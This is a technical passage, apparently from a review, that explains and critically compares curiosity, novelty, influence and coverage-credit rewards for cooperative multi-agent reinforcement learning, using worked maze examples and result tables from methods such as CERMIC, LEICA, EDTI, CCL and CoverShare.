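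The weight γ is the information that the current context shares with the previous context and the last extrinsic reward. Early in training, the agent's model of its teammates is poor and changes erratically, so γ is low and the model has little effect on curiosity. The model's influence grows as it becomes more consistent. Because γ scales only the teammate model's contribution, an agent that can't yet model its teammates well is still curious.

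In theory, the intrinsic reward is the square root of the change in the agent's beliefs about the module's parameters after a transition. Pan and colleagues prove that in a simplified, linear environment this reward always lies within a factor of √2 of a scaled version of an established exploration bonus that shrinks as data accumulate. The experiments use an approximation that is easier to compute:

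$$r_t = \sqrt{D_{KL}\big(p(x_t \mid s_t, a_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)}$$

The divergence measures how far the code is from a fixed standard normal distribution. If the code is a single number with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is 2 (with natural logarithms) and the reward is about 1.41. The formula does not compare beliefs before and after learning, so the proof does not cover it, and the reward need not fall to zero in a familiar place. In one recorded episode of Balance, the reward did decline over time, with peaks when agents first met.

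Pan and colleagues tested CERMIC on 15 tasks from three benchmarks, made up of nine robot-coordination tasks, four social games and two StarCraft battles. They trained the agents with sparse rewards and scored them with the benchmarks' original, denser rewards. The baselines included MAPPO, QMIX (a widely used value-factorisation method) and three methods with curiosity or related intrinsic rewards, including ICES, which rewards agents for their individual contributions. The table shows six of the tasks, with win rates for the one StarCraft battle among them and average rewards or returns for the others.

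| Task | MAPPO | MAPPO with random actions | MAPPO with Dynamic Bottleneck | ICES | MAPPO with CERMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.08 | 1.22 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 1.44 |
| Balance | 60.3 | 63.3 | 55.2 | 63.2 | 67.3 |
| Flocking | −0.37 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.63 | 1.06 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.02 | 5.33 | 5.08 | 7.20 | 7.11 |
| Clean Up | 74.2 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| StarCraft, Protoss 5 v 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

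Adding CERMIC improved both MAPPO and QMIX on all 15 tasks. The better of the two combinations scored highest on 11 tasks and tied for first on another, although choosing the better one after seeing the results favours CERMIC. Some of the leads are tiny, such as 1.57 against 1.56 for ICES on the Disperse task. Pan and colleagues do not state how many training runs the scores average, so it is hard to judge which of the smaller differences are real.

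The column for Dynamic Bottleneck, a curiosity reward designed for single agents, is the most informative about curiosity that ignores teammates. Adding this reward lowered MAPPO's score on six of the 15 tasks. For these teams, it was about as useful as occasional random actions, which involve no curiosity. MAPPO with random actions did better than MAPPO with Dynamic Bottleneck on eight tasks and worse on six.

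Removing the part of CERMIC's training that compresses the code and adjusts it to the teammates lowered the score on Clean Up from 78.1 to 71.5, below that of MAPPO alone. On Flocking, the score fell from 1.06 to 0.72, still far above MAPPO's −0.37. Replacing the graph of teammates with an ordinary recurrent memory lowered the score on all five tasks tested, to 0.78 on Flocking and 75.2 on Clean Up. Modelling teammates explicitly therefore seems to help, but much of the gain on Flocking came from other parts of the module.

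Learning to model teammates also takes time, and CERMIC improved more slowly than some baselines at first. It learned faster when the researchers pretrained the detector and the graph's encoders, using the other agents' true states and positions as targets. These are available in a simulator but usually not to a team of physical robots.

Of the three responses to separate curiosity, only CERMIC was tested directly with random noise. Pan and colleagues added "random box" noise to two tasks, one with a single partner and one with both teammates and adversaries. CERMIC's learning curves were steadier than those of the other methods, with narrower error bands, and this advantage was larger than without noise. Steadier learning is a weaker result than a higher score, and the test does not vary how predictable the teammates are.

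### Predicting influence under randomised play

A team can also base a reward on predictions without using their uncertainty. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) study teams whose opponents change strategy between episodes. Their method, LEICA, gives each agent two predictors, one for the state features that the team's actions change immediately, such as the team's own positions, and one for features that respond later, such as the opponents' positions. LEICA then measures how much a small change in the first group of features would alter the prediction for the second.

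The reward for agent i is

$$r^i_t = \sum_j w_j\, \Delta^i_{t,j}$$

where $\Delta^i_{t,j}$ is the predicted change that the agent's action makes to feature j, minus the average change over the actions it might have taken. The weight $w_j$ is large for features with a strong influence on the opponents, and later in training for features that affect the expected return. An agent earns nothing for a wrong prediction. LEICA's gains are therefore evidence for rewarding influence and not for curiosity.

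LEICA's performance depended heavily on subtracting the average. After training against ten opponent configurations, LEICA won 76% of battles against them, and MAPPO won 54%. Rewarding every predicted change without subtracting the average lowered LEICA's win rate to 29%.

Kim and colleagues also replaced a share of either the opponents' or the team's own actions in these battles with random ones. The table shows win rates against the opponent configurations from training, over five battle scenarios with eight runs each.

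| Share of random actions | Opponents randomised: LEICA | Opponents randomised: MAPPO | Own team randomised: LEICA | Own team randomised: MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 28% | 60% | 52% |
| 20% | 84% | 64% | 50% | 40% |
| 40% | 96% | 96% | 30% | 29% |

Opponents that act at random fight badly, so win rates rise with the randomness, and the left half of the table is weak evidence of how well LEICA copes with unpredictability. Randomising the team's own actions is a closer test of how it handles unpredictable teammates. LEICA kept a lead of 8 to 10 percentage points when 10% or 20% of those actions were random, but the lead disappeared at 40%. These tests compared LEICA only with MAPPO, not with agents rewarded for prediction error, so they don't show whether such agents would have followed the randomly acting units around instead of trying to win.

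## Rewarding each agent for what it adds to the team's coverage

If every agent receives the team's total coverage as its reward, the credit assignment problem returns. Suppose agent A has seen rooms 1, 2 and 3 of the six-room maze and agent B has seen rooms 3 and 4. The team has covered four rooms, so each agent receives 4. If A then enters room 5 while B goes back to room 3, both receive 5, although B's visit added nothing to the team's coverage.

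A more useful number for B is its *leave-one-out credit*, the coverage the team would lose without it. Without B, the team would still have seen rooms 1, 2 and 3, so B's credit is one room. Without A, it would have seen only rooms 3 and 4, so A's credit is two. B's return to room 3 adds nothing to its credit, whatever A finds in the meantime. The credits add up to three rooms although the team saw four, because both agents visited room 3 and neither gets credit for it. If both had seen the same four rooms, neither would get any credit, although the team needs one of them to cover those rooms.

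Most rewards that address this credit problem measure novelty or entropy rather than predictive uncertainty. Novelty and entropy depend on how often agents have visited a place. The flickering wall in room 3 distorts such a reward only if the reward counts observations instead of true positions.

### Combining the agents' novelty estimates

Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use every agent's experience to calculate each agent's reward. In their experiments, the novelty of a place to an agent that has visited it N times is $1/N^{0.7}$. Suppose A has been in room 1 four times and B has just entered it for the first time. The room's novelty is 0.38 for A and 1 for B, averaging 0.69. The table shows the reward each agent would receive in room 1.

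| Reward | What the agent receives | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Its own novelty | 0.38 | 1 |
| Minimum | The lowest novelty among all agents | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Covering | Its own novelty if that is above the team's average, otherwise nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Burrowing | Its own novelty if that is below the team's average, otherwise nothing | 0.38 | 0 |

The minimum reward discourages B from repeating A's work. The burrowing reward keeps each agent in the area it knows better than its teammates do, until it reaches a dead end. A fifth option, leader-follower, gives the first agent the burrowing reward and the others the covering reward.

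Because the best reward for a task isn't known in advance, Iqbal and Sha trained a set of policies for each reward, all on the same stored experience. A selector chose one set at the start of each episode and learned from the task reward which set did best. They tested this in a grid world where 10% of actions were random and holes in the floor sometimes sent agents back to the start. The table gives the average number of treasures, out of a maximum of 2, that two agents found per episode over six runs.

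| Task | Independent | Minimum | Covering | Burrowing | Leader-follower | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect all treasures between them | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.13 | 1.98 | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| Both collect the same treasure | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| Each collects its own treasure | 1.39 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2.00 |

The rewards that spread the agents out did best when the agents had to divide the work, but did poorly when they had to go to the same place. The minimum reward probably failed there because the first agent to explore the area around the goal leaves no reward for the others, as with the smallest-error reward of Delos Reyes and colleagues.

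On the first task, the selector did better than one that chose at random. It also did better than one that chose among several sets of policies all trained on the independent reward, so having more options was not enough to explain its gain. However, the selector spends episodes trying sets that don't work. When three agents had to collect the same treasure, it averaged 1.80 treasures, while the leader-follower reward alone reached the maximum of 3.

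Iqbal and Sha's method needs every agent's novelty function during training. Jiang, Ding and Lu (2024), in *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing*, restrict communication to one number per agent per step, the novelty $u^j$ of agent j's latest observation. Every agent then receives the sum:

$$r_{\text{nov}} = \sum_j u^j$$

This helps when an agent in a familiar corridor has a teammate in a new room, because the team's situation is new even though the first agent's own novelty is low. The sum is still low when both agents are in familiar places they have never occupied at the same time. It also brings back the credit problem, since B is rewarded for whatever A discovers. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a second reward for actions that help others explore.

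### Influence on what happens to a teammate

Leave-one-out credit undervalues some agents. Suppose a door stays open only while an agent stands on a switch. The agent on the switch sees nothing new and gets no credit, but its teammate could not have entered the next room without it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, add a reward for such help to each agent's own curiosity reward. If $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the state and action of agent i, and $s_2'$ is agent 2's next state, then agent 1 receives

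$$\log\frac{p(s_2' \mid s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}$$

The denominator is the model's probability of agent 2's next state without information about agent 1. Suppose agent 2 walks through the door, and agent 1 has been on the switch in 10% of such attempts so far. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is 0.1, so agent 1 receives log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. An agent that moves around without affecting its teammate receives nothing. The reward shrinks as agent 1 helps more often, falling to one bit once it has been on the switch in half of the attempts.

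This reward is the same whether the door leads to the prize or to an empty cupboard. A second version, exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI), weights the influence by what agent 2 can expect to gain:

$$u_2 + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2)}\right)V_2$$

Here $u_2$ is agent 2's own curiosity reward and $V_2$ is the task and curiosity rewards it can expect from then on. In the example, the factor in brackets is 0.9, so a room with nothing left to find adds almost nothing.

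Wang and colleagues tested both versions with PPO over five random seeds. In a 30 × 30 maze, two agents had to use switches to let each other through a door. Agents with either influence reward learned to do this within 9,000 updates, but agents with only the same individual curiosity did not. Agents that received their teammate's rewards and expected gains directly, without a comparison with what would have happened anyway, also failed. In a second maze, only two of the six pairs of switches and doors mattered. After 7,400 updates, the first version still rewarded all the doors about equally, while EDTI rewarded the useful pairs more.

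Another test shows how spreading out can conflict with cooperation. On a 10 × 10 island, nine treasures are worth 10 points each, and two agents collect them fastest by splitting up. A beast is worth 300 points, but it takes eight hits to kill, and an agent that attacks it alone dies after five. A team that has learned to split up scores at most 90 and has little reason to try a joint attack, since one agent usually dies if they don't both keep attacking. Influence rewards encourage the agents to be near the beast together, because each then affects how much damage the other takes. Agents with these rewards learned to kill it.

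The additional reward of Jiang and colleagues uses only the novelty numbers that agents already exchange. At the end of an episode, agent i receives for each of its actions

$$z^j \log\frac{p(a^i \mid o^i, z^j)}{\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)}$$

where $z^j$ is the discounted novelty that teammate j collected from that moment on and $\pi^i$ is agent i's policy. Suppose agent i steps on the switch half the time, but 80% of the time in cases where j then collected a novelty of 2. Stepping on the switch earns 2 × ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.94. If the action and j's novelty are unrelated, the logarithm is zero. Jiang and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds, the cooking game Overcooked and StarCraft battles, and found that performance fell when they removed either the shared novelty or the influence reward.

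### Entropy for one agent, the team or the mixture

A team can also maximise the entropy of its visits directly. Zamboni and colleagues compare a *disjoint* objective, in which each agent i maximises its own entropy $H(d_i)$, with a *joint* objective, the entropy H(d) of the team's combined positions, and a *mixture* objective, the entropy of the N agents' averaged visits:

$$\tilde d(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i(s), \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(d_i) \;\le\; H(\tilde d) \;\le\; \max_i H(d_i) + \log N$$

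De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, split the mixture's entropy into two parts:

$$H(\tilde d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(d_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_{KL}(d_i \,\|\, \tilde d)$$

The second part measures how much the agents' visits differ. For example, when A visits rooms 1, 2, 3 and 3 and B visits rooms 1, 2, 4 and 4, this part accounts for 0.5 of the team's 2 bits of entropy. When B copies A's visits, this part is zero.

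In the long run, the mixture objective does not force agents to split up. Two agents reach the maximum of 2.58 bits whether each spreads its visits evenly over all six rooms or each takes three different rooms. But if each agent has time for only three visits per episode, the team can cover six rooms only by dividing them. Zamboni and colleagues therefore maximise the expected entropy of a single episode. They also bound how far the entropy over a few episodes can fall below its long-run value. For two agents in six rooms, the bound is about 3.5 times looser for the joint objective than for the mixture, because the joint distribution covers 36 combinations of rooms.

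The main test had two agents in two rooms separated by a door, which stayed open only while one agent stood on a switch. The agents trained with the same algorithm for each objective, without a task reward, in 50-step episodes. Agents with the disjoint objective spread out over the area they could reach without help and lost any incentive to cooperate. Agents with the joint objective reached high joint entropy without covering the rooms evenly, because there are so many combinations of positions. Agents with the mixture objective divided the space between them.

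The researchers then gave the agents a sparse task reward. Agents pretrained on the mixture objective learned faster than agents that started from scratch. Pretraining on the disjoint objective made learning worse because it left the policies almost deterministic. In a second environment, two agents each controlled one joint of a robot arm. After pretraining on the mixture objective, they reached the targets about as well as agents that had trained on the task for 20,000 samples. These results come from only four runs per setting, and none of the agents received a curiosity reward based on prediction.

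### When agents have to meet

Some tasks give no reward for spreading out. If a door opens only when agents A and B both stand in front of it, B gets no leave-one-out credit for going there once A has been, and the mixture entropy is higher when the agents are in different rooms.

Aydeniz and colleagues designed their Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood (CCL) reward for tasks that need close coordination. It compares an agent's observation with a *counterfactual*, the observation the same agent had one step earlier, in the light of what its teammates observe now:

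$$\hat r^i = \log p(o_t^i \mid o_t^{-i}) - \log p(o_{t-1}^i \mid o_t^{-i})$$

where $o_t^{-i}$ stands for the teammates' observations. Suppose that when B was in room 6 in the past, A was there 20% of the time and in room 5 only 5% of the time. If A moves from room 5 to join B in room 6, the formula gives ln(0.20/0.05), or 1.39. Joining a teammate can therefore earn a reward even if the room is familiar.

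The algorithm estimates this quantity from stored observations:

1. A fixed random network turns each agent's observation into four numbers, and the algorithm joins them into one list for the team.
2. It makes a second list in which agent i's four numbers come from its previous observation.
3. For each list, it measures the distance to the kth nearest list in the episode's memory, and it keeps the larger distance.
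4. It counts how many of agent i's own past entries lie within that distance of its current entry ($n_{\text{act}}$) and of its previous entry ($n_{\text{cf}}$).
5. It computes $\hat r^i = \psi(n_{\text{act}}+1) - \psi(n_{\text{cf}}+1)$, where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm.
6. The reward is $\log(1 + e^{-\hat r^i})$, limited to at most 5.

The minus sign in the last step reverses the definition. If the new observation has one neighbour and the previous one had seven, $\hat r^i$ is −1.59 and the reward is 1.78. With the counts swapped, the reward is 0.19. The agent earns more for an observation that is rare in its own history, and its teammates affect the result only through the distance in step 3. Aydeniz and colleagues say the transformation is meant to keep the reward positive and stable. Standard nearest-neighbour estimates of shared information also subtract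 such counts, so with this sign the reward may measure how strongly the agent's observation depends on its teammates'. But it is closer to a novelty reward than its definition suggests. It also gives an agent 0.69 per step when its observation doesn't change.

In the main test, simulated rovers had 50 steps to find a point of interest, and the team received its reward only at the end. A point counted only if a set number of rovers observed it at the same time. All teams trained with MAPPO, over ten seeds. The comparison method, *local entropy*, rewards each agent for observations far from those it has already made in the episode.

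In the hardest version, the whole team of 3, 4, 5 or 6 rovers had to observe a single distant point together. Teams trained on local entropy failed, while teams trained on CCL learned to do it and reached high rewards. With two points and teams of 6, 8 or 10 rovers, of which 3, 4 or 5 had to meet, local entropy did moderately well and CCL did better each time. Movement maps from the single-point version show the local-entropy rovers clustering in the same areas, so rewarding varied individual observations did not spread the team out.

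Adding some local entropy to CCL sped up learning when there were two points, but it helped less when there was only one. The best weight on local entropy was 0.5 where local entropy alone did moderately well and 0.1 where local entropy alone failed.

Part of CCL's advantage may have come from task information in its reward. When a rover came within range of a point, the algorithm multiplied the rover's curiosity reward by the point's value. The paper describes this for CCL and the combined reward but not for local entropy alone. CCL also beat local entropy without the multiplier in three small games against an adversary, so the multiplier cannot explain the whole advantage. The researchers did not test a MAPPO team with no curiosity reward or one with a random curiosity reward.

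A team can also alternate between spreading out and acting together. *Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication* (2026) considers agents that search for a target and can sometimes pool their beliefs about where it is. Pooling too early makes them choose similar positions, which reduces the team's coverage towards that of a single agent. The method therefore pools beliefs only when

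$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{H(b_i)}{\log_2 |S|} < \theta$$

where $b_i$ is agent i's belief, |S| the number of possible states and θ a threshold. In the maze, the ratio is 1 while the prize could be in any room. Once each agent has narrowed it down to two rooms, it is 1/2.58, or 0.39. With a threshold of 0.5, the agents would search separately at first and pool what they know for the final approach.

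### Complementary routes for parallel policies

Credit is simpler to compute when the agents cannot affect each other, as when each acts in its own copy of an environment. Simulators often run many such copies at once, usually with the same policy in each. De Paola and colleagues instead trained a different policy for each copy and rewarded them all with the entropy of their pooled state visits. In grid worlds with 43 states, two or six such policies reached more states and a higher entropy than a single policy with the same number of episodes. A learner using their data could also reach goals in more places.

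Specialisation leaves each policy with less data to learn from. *K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) trained 1, 10 or 50 policies on 1,000 copies of a simulated four-legged robot. On open ground, the single policy reached the highest entropy, since it learned from all 1,000 copies. In the harder terrains, with stepped pyramids or caves, the 50 policies did best.

In both studies, every policy receives the same pooled score, so the credit problem remains. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare*, keep this shared score but add a curiosity reward and divide it by leave-one-out credit. The curiosity reward combines visit counts, the error of predictive models and the disagreement between them. If $C_j$ is the set of states that policy j has visited in the current episode, policy i's credit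 is

$$\ell_i = \Big|\bigcup_j C_j\Big| - \Big|\bigcup_{j\neq i} C_j\Big|, \qquad c_i = \ell_i + \frac{0.5}{o(s_i)}$$

where $o(s_i)$ is the number of policies that have visited the state policy i has just entered. The method, CoverShare, smooths this credit over time and turns it into weights that average 1:

$$w_i = 0.1 + 0.9\,N\,\frac{e^{c_i/0.5}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/0.5}}$$

It then rescales the weighted rewards so that their total stays the same. In the maze example, suppose A has just entered room 3, which both policies have visited, and B has just entered room 4. Without smoothing, A's credit is 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 and B's is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the weights are 1.57 and 0.43. If each had earned a curiosity reward of 1, these would also be their new rewards. The total is still 2, so a larger overall reward cannot explain any gain.

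The orchard test used a map of a 6.7-hectare site with 107 row segments, each visible only from certain positions on the road. Six routes started from the same entrance. The researchers trained all the policies on routes of 40 actions, then ran them for longer. The table shows the expected number of segments visible from at least one of the six routes, averaged over eight seeds.

| Training reward | 40 actions | 80 actions | 120 actions |
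|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled entropy only | 0.22 | 3.18 | 8.32 |
| With a count bonus | 0.30 | 3.97 | 9.96 |
| With the curiosity reward, no credit | 0.43 | 4.99 | 11.87 |
| CoverShare, six policies | 17.84 | 22.52 | 28.38 |
| CoverShare, one policy run six times | 8.28 | 17.12 | 24.96 |

The bottom row shows that a single CoverShare policy, run six times, covered far more than the six policies trained without credit. Much of the gain therefore came from policies that travelled further rather than from complementary routes. Complementary routes more than doubled the coverage at 40 actions but added only 14% at 120. The simulation used a single site and counted segments a scout could have seen, not segments that anyone inspected.

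### Coverage credit and predictive uncertainty

Leave-one-out credit has a counterpart for predictive uncertainty. *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (2026) defines the *redundancy* of a team's plans as the sum of the robots' separate information gains minus the gain of the whole team:

$$R = \sum_i I_i - I_{\text{joint}}$$

Suppose two agents know only that the prize is equally likely to be in any of the six rooms. Looking into one room yields 0.65 bits. If both plan to look into the same one, their separate gains add up to 1.30 bits, but the team learns only 0.65, so the redundancy is 0.65. If they choose different rooms, the team learns 1.25 bits and the redundancy falls to 0.05. The method has the robots commit to plans in a fixed order and corrects their gains so that they add up to what the team learns. In the maze, the second agent would get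 nothing for choosing the same room as the first and 0.60 bits for choosing another.

ICES, a baseline in Pan and colleagues' tests, also bases credit on uncertainty. *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced ICES, estimates how much each agent's action contributes to *Bayesian surprise*, the change in a model's beliefs about the team's next state. Each agent receives its own share, so the method does not have to divide a team reward, and the paper reports that the method also reduces the noisy-TV problem. ICES uses separate policies for exploring and for earning the task reward, so we cannot tell from its good scores in those tests how much the surprise signal helped.

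Cao and colleagues compare novelty, prediction error and coverage credit more directly. They trained six policies with each reward on two small maps, using the same networks, the same number of steps and eight seeds. One map had rooms joined by narrow passages, and the other had six branches leading from a central hub. The table gives the total number of distinct states the six policies visited in 20 steps each.

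| Reward | Rooms and passages | Six branches |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled entropy only | 12.75 | 20.19 |
| Count bonus | 12.79 | 20.21 |
| ICM | 12.77 | 20.20 |
| RND | 12.76 | 20.19 |
| Combined curiosity reward, no credit | 12.84 | 20.26 |
| CoverShare | 14.04 | 20.82 |

The two rewards based on prediction error, ICM and RND, did no better than a visit count, and none of the three improved noticeably on pooled entropy. Coverage credit raised the number of states by 10% on the first map and 3% on the second. CoverShare uses the same curiosity reward as the row above it but divides it among the agents, so the difference comes from who receives the reward, not from the signal.

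Two controls support this reading. Computing the credit as usual but assigning it to the policies in reverse order gave coverage of 12.66 states on the first map, slightly below the version without credit. Fixed unequal weights gave 12.83 states. The gain therefore depended on giving each policy the credit it had earned.

Applying the same credit weights to the pooled entropy score instead of the curiosity reward raised coverage to 18.16 states on the first map and 24.24 on the second. This was a far larger improvement than any curiosity reward produced.

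The comparison is weaker evidence about prediction error in harder environments. Every state had its own label, so the policies never had to deal with rooms that look alike. A model that sees a separate label for each state also learns little about one state from another, so its prediction error behaves much like a visit count. ICM and RND might have helped more with a larger weight, since the pooled entropy score probably dominated training. On a map with random transitions, CoverShare's lead over pooled entropy was still consistent across seeds but was only 0.21 states.

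CoverShare's gains also vary widely between tasks. On seven public benchmarks, it visited an average of 16% more states than pooled entropy, but the gain was 50% in CliffWalking, a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and about 1.5% in FrozenLake, where the agent slips on ice. Each training update took 2.8 times as long as with pooled entropy alone, mostly because of the predictive models behind the curiosity reward.

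## Exploring mazes with a shared map and limited communication

A team that shares a map can see which areas no member has visited, without needing a visit count or a predictive model. Keeping the map shared is difficult when messages are short and teammates are often out of range. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for small teams that search unknown mazes for a hidden target under these limits. The paper presents every part of the system as a way to reduce predictive uncertainty. That description fits the networks that build the maps and generate the messages, but it fits the exploration reward poorly, because the reward depends mainly on which parts of the map are still missing.

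### Building a map from camera images

The agents search mazes from Memory-Maze, a benchmark that generates a new 3-D layout for every episode. The mazes range from 15 × 15 to 39 × 39 cells. Each agent has a forward-facing camera with a 75-degree field of view and senses its own speed and turning rate. It can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay still.

One network converts each of an agent's camera images into a small top-down picture of floor and walls. A recurrent network estimates where the agent was when it captured the image by adding up its movements from a known starting point. The agent then adds the picture to its map at the estimated position.

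Fang and colleagues emphasise that units in the recurrent network developed hexagonal activity patterns like those of grid cells, neurons that help mammals keep track of where they are. Without this network, the maps were fragmented and distorted. The researchers describe the patterns as emerging without spatial supervision, but the training targets were the activities of simulated cells that each respond to one place, and those activities depend on the agent's true position. The image network was also trained on true top-down maps. Both kinds of training data are easy to get only in a simulator.

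A third network estimates where a teammate is and how far away, and both the messages and the reward depend on these estimates. It uses the agent's own movements and the teammate's, which it infers from three to five successive frames when the teammate is in view. Some of its units respond only to the teammate's position. Switching off 20 units tuned to distance worsened the distance estimates much more than switching off 20 units at random.

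### Telling a teammate what it will need

Suppose agent A has explored part of a maze and agent B is about to explore another part. A could send its whole map, but B may already know much of it or never need it. Fang and colleagues start from the *information bottleneck*, a principle for compressing data while keeping what helps to predict something else. If $S_A$ is what A knows, $S_B$ what B knows, m the message and $O_B$ B's next observation, the loss to minimise is

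$$\mathcal{L}_{IB} = -I(m;\, O_B \mid S_B) + \beta\, I(S_A;\, m)$$

where I is the information two quantities share. The first term rewards the message for reducing B's uncertainty about what it will see next, beyond what B could work out for itself. The second term charges for the message's length, and a larger β (a different quantity from the weight on a curiosity reward) forces shorter messages.

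In the six-room maze, suppose each room has a 50% chance of containing a table, A has visited rooms 1 and 4, and B is about to enter room 4. With β = 0.5, the possible messages compare as follows.

| What A sends | Bits about B's next view | Bits sent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether room 4 has a table, which B does not know | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Whether room 4 has a table, which B already knows | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
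| Whether room 1 has a table | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the message that B needs is better than silence. However, the formula covers only one step ahead, so if A had found the prize in room 6, telling B would reduce the loss only if it changed where B went next.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for large maps, so the system minimises an upper bound, up to a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{VIB} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(O_B \mid z, S_B)\big] + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid S_A)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

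An encoder turns A's map, a grid of 64 × 64 pixels, into a probability distribution q for each number in the message z, then samples z from these distributions. A decoder tries to reconstruct a map from z. The second term penalizes each number whose distribution differs from a standard normal distribution, so a number that carries no information adds no penalty.

Fang and colleagues trained the message network with β = 1. Under the exact loss, this would remove any reason to communicate. A message can't give B more information about its next view than the message contains, so the loss is never below 0, and sending nothing already gives 0. The upper bound behaves differently because the decoder predicts each pixel separately. If one bit settles whether a wall runs through 20 pixels, the reconstruction error falls by up to 20 bits, while the message adds about one bit to the bound. Sending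 messages therefore lowers the bound, but more because of the decoder than because of B's needs.

The decoder in the supplement also receives only the message, not $S_B$, so it can't assign zero value to what B already knows. In practice, training produces a good map compressor, which reduces 4,096 pixels to 128 numbers with a reconstruction error below 5%.

A separate rule decides when to send a message. Each agent typically starts an episode with ten message tokens and regains one every 60 steps. It can reach only teammates that it estimates to be within 5 cells. A small classifier decides whether to use a token based on the share of the map the agent has explored, its remaining tokens, its confidence in its local map, the number of open cells around it and its type of location (junction, corridor, dead end or open area). An agent that receives a map merges it with its own, preferring newer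 and more confident entries. When confidence is equal, walls take precedence over open floor.

Trained agents sent most of their messages at central junctions and from deep inside long dead ends. Fang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents implicitly model what their teammates believe, since a report from a dead end can save a teammate the trip. But none of the classifier's inputs describes what the teammate knows. A large weight on the "dead end" input would produce the same pattern even if every teammate had already been there.

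The messages influenced behaviour. At forks where one path was unexplored and the other known, agents chose the unexplored path significantly more often when they could communicate (150 trials per condition). In tests that replaced genuine messages with false ones, a receiver given a false target went to it and stayed away from the real goal, and a receiver given a false map kept colliding with real walls.

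### Choosing one of 16 regions

A high-level policy decides where each agent goes. It divides the agent's map into a 4 × 4 grid of regions and describes each region by three numbers: the share of its cells that the agent knows, the share of those that are walkable, and whether an agent is there. A network trained with MAPPO takes these 48 numbers and outputs a probability for each of the 16 regions.

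Every 20 steps, the policy picks a region, and A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, plans the route there, so the policy doesn't have to learn to navigate around walls. In the largest mazes, a region is about 10 × 10 cells, so the policy can send two agents to different parts of the maze but can't choose which of two neighbouring corridors each one takes.

This division of labour makes exploration much easier, whatever the reward. An agent that picked regions at random would still make long, directed trips across the maze, whereas one that picked single steps at random would mostly wander around its starting point. The reward for reaching the target is therefore less sparse than it would be for agents that learned every turn themselves.

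### A curiosity reward computed from the map

Fang and colleagues call their reward an enhanced version of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the method that rewards errors in predicting learned features. A figure caption describes it as based on the agent's "inability to predict the consequences of its actions". In the methods, however, they write that the module does not rely on a learned forward model. It is a weighted sum of three terms:

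$$r = 1.0\, r_{\text{curiosity}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{coord}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{explore}}$$

The curiosity term rewards the agent for choosing a region on the *frontier*, the boundary between mapped and unmapped ground. The algorithm finds every known, walkable cell next to an unknown one and gives more weight to cells that are close to the agent or have many unknown neighbours. The agent receives the normalised total weight for the region it picked.

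The coordination term pays for distance from teammates. If $\hat d_{ij}$ is the estimated distance in cells between agents i and j, then

$$r^i_{\text{coord}} = \sum_{j \neq i} \min\left(\frac{\hat d_{ij}}{10},\, 1\right) \cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat d_{ij} \ge 3]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the agents are at least 3 cells apart and 0 otherwise. Two agents that are 2 cells apart get nothing for this, at 6 cells each gets 0.6, and from 10 cells onwards each gets the full 1.

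The exploration term rewards an agent for each newly mapped cell within 2 cells of it that is new to the whole team, weighted by $e^{-0.1d}$, where d is the cell's distance from the agent. With the term's weight of 0.3, a new cell two cells away adds about 0.25.

Fang and colleagues describe the coordination term as a reward for choosing well-separated goals, but its formula contains only the agents' current distance, so every region gives the same reward at the moment of choice. The choice affects the term only through the agents' later distances. Two agents in separate corridors on either side of a thin wall earn nothing from it, although they are dividing the work. The term also discourages contact, because it keeps rising until agents are 10 cells apart, while messages reach only 5 cells. Because it is summed over teammates, its weighted maximum rises from 0.5 with two agents, half that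 of the frontier term, to 2 with five agents, twice that of the frontier term.

### Why a flickering wall hardly matters

The flickering wall in room 3 of the six-room maze trapped an agent rewarded for prediction error. A reward function computed from the map gives a reward for room 3 only when an agent first maps it. After that, the room's cells are known and have no unknown cells next to them, and the flicker doesn't change this. The remaining frontier is further along the corridor, towards room 6. Rooms that look alike don't cause problems either, as with other rewards computed from a map.

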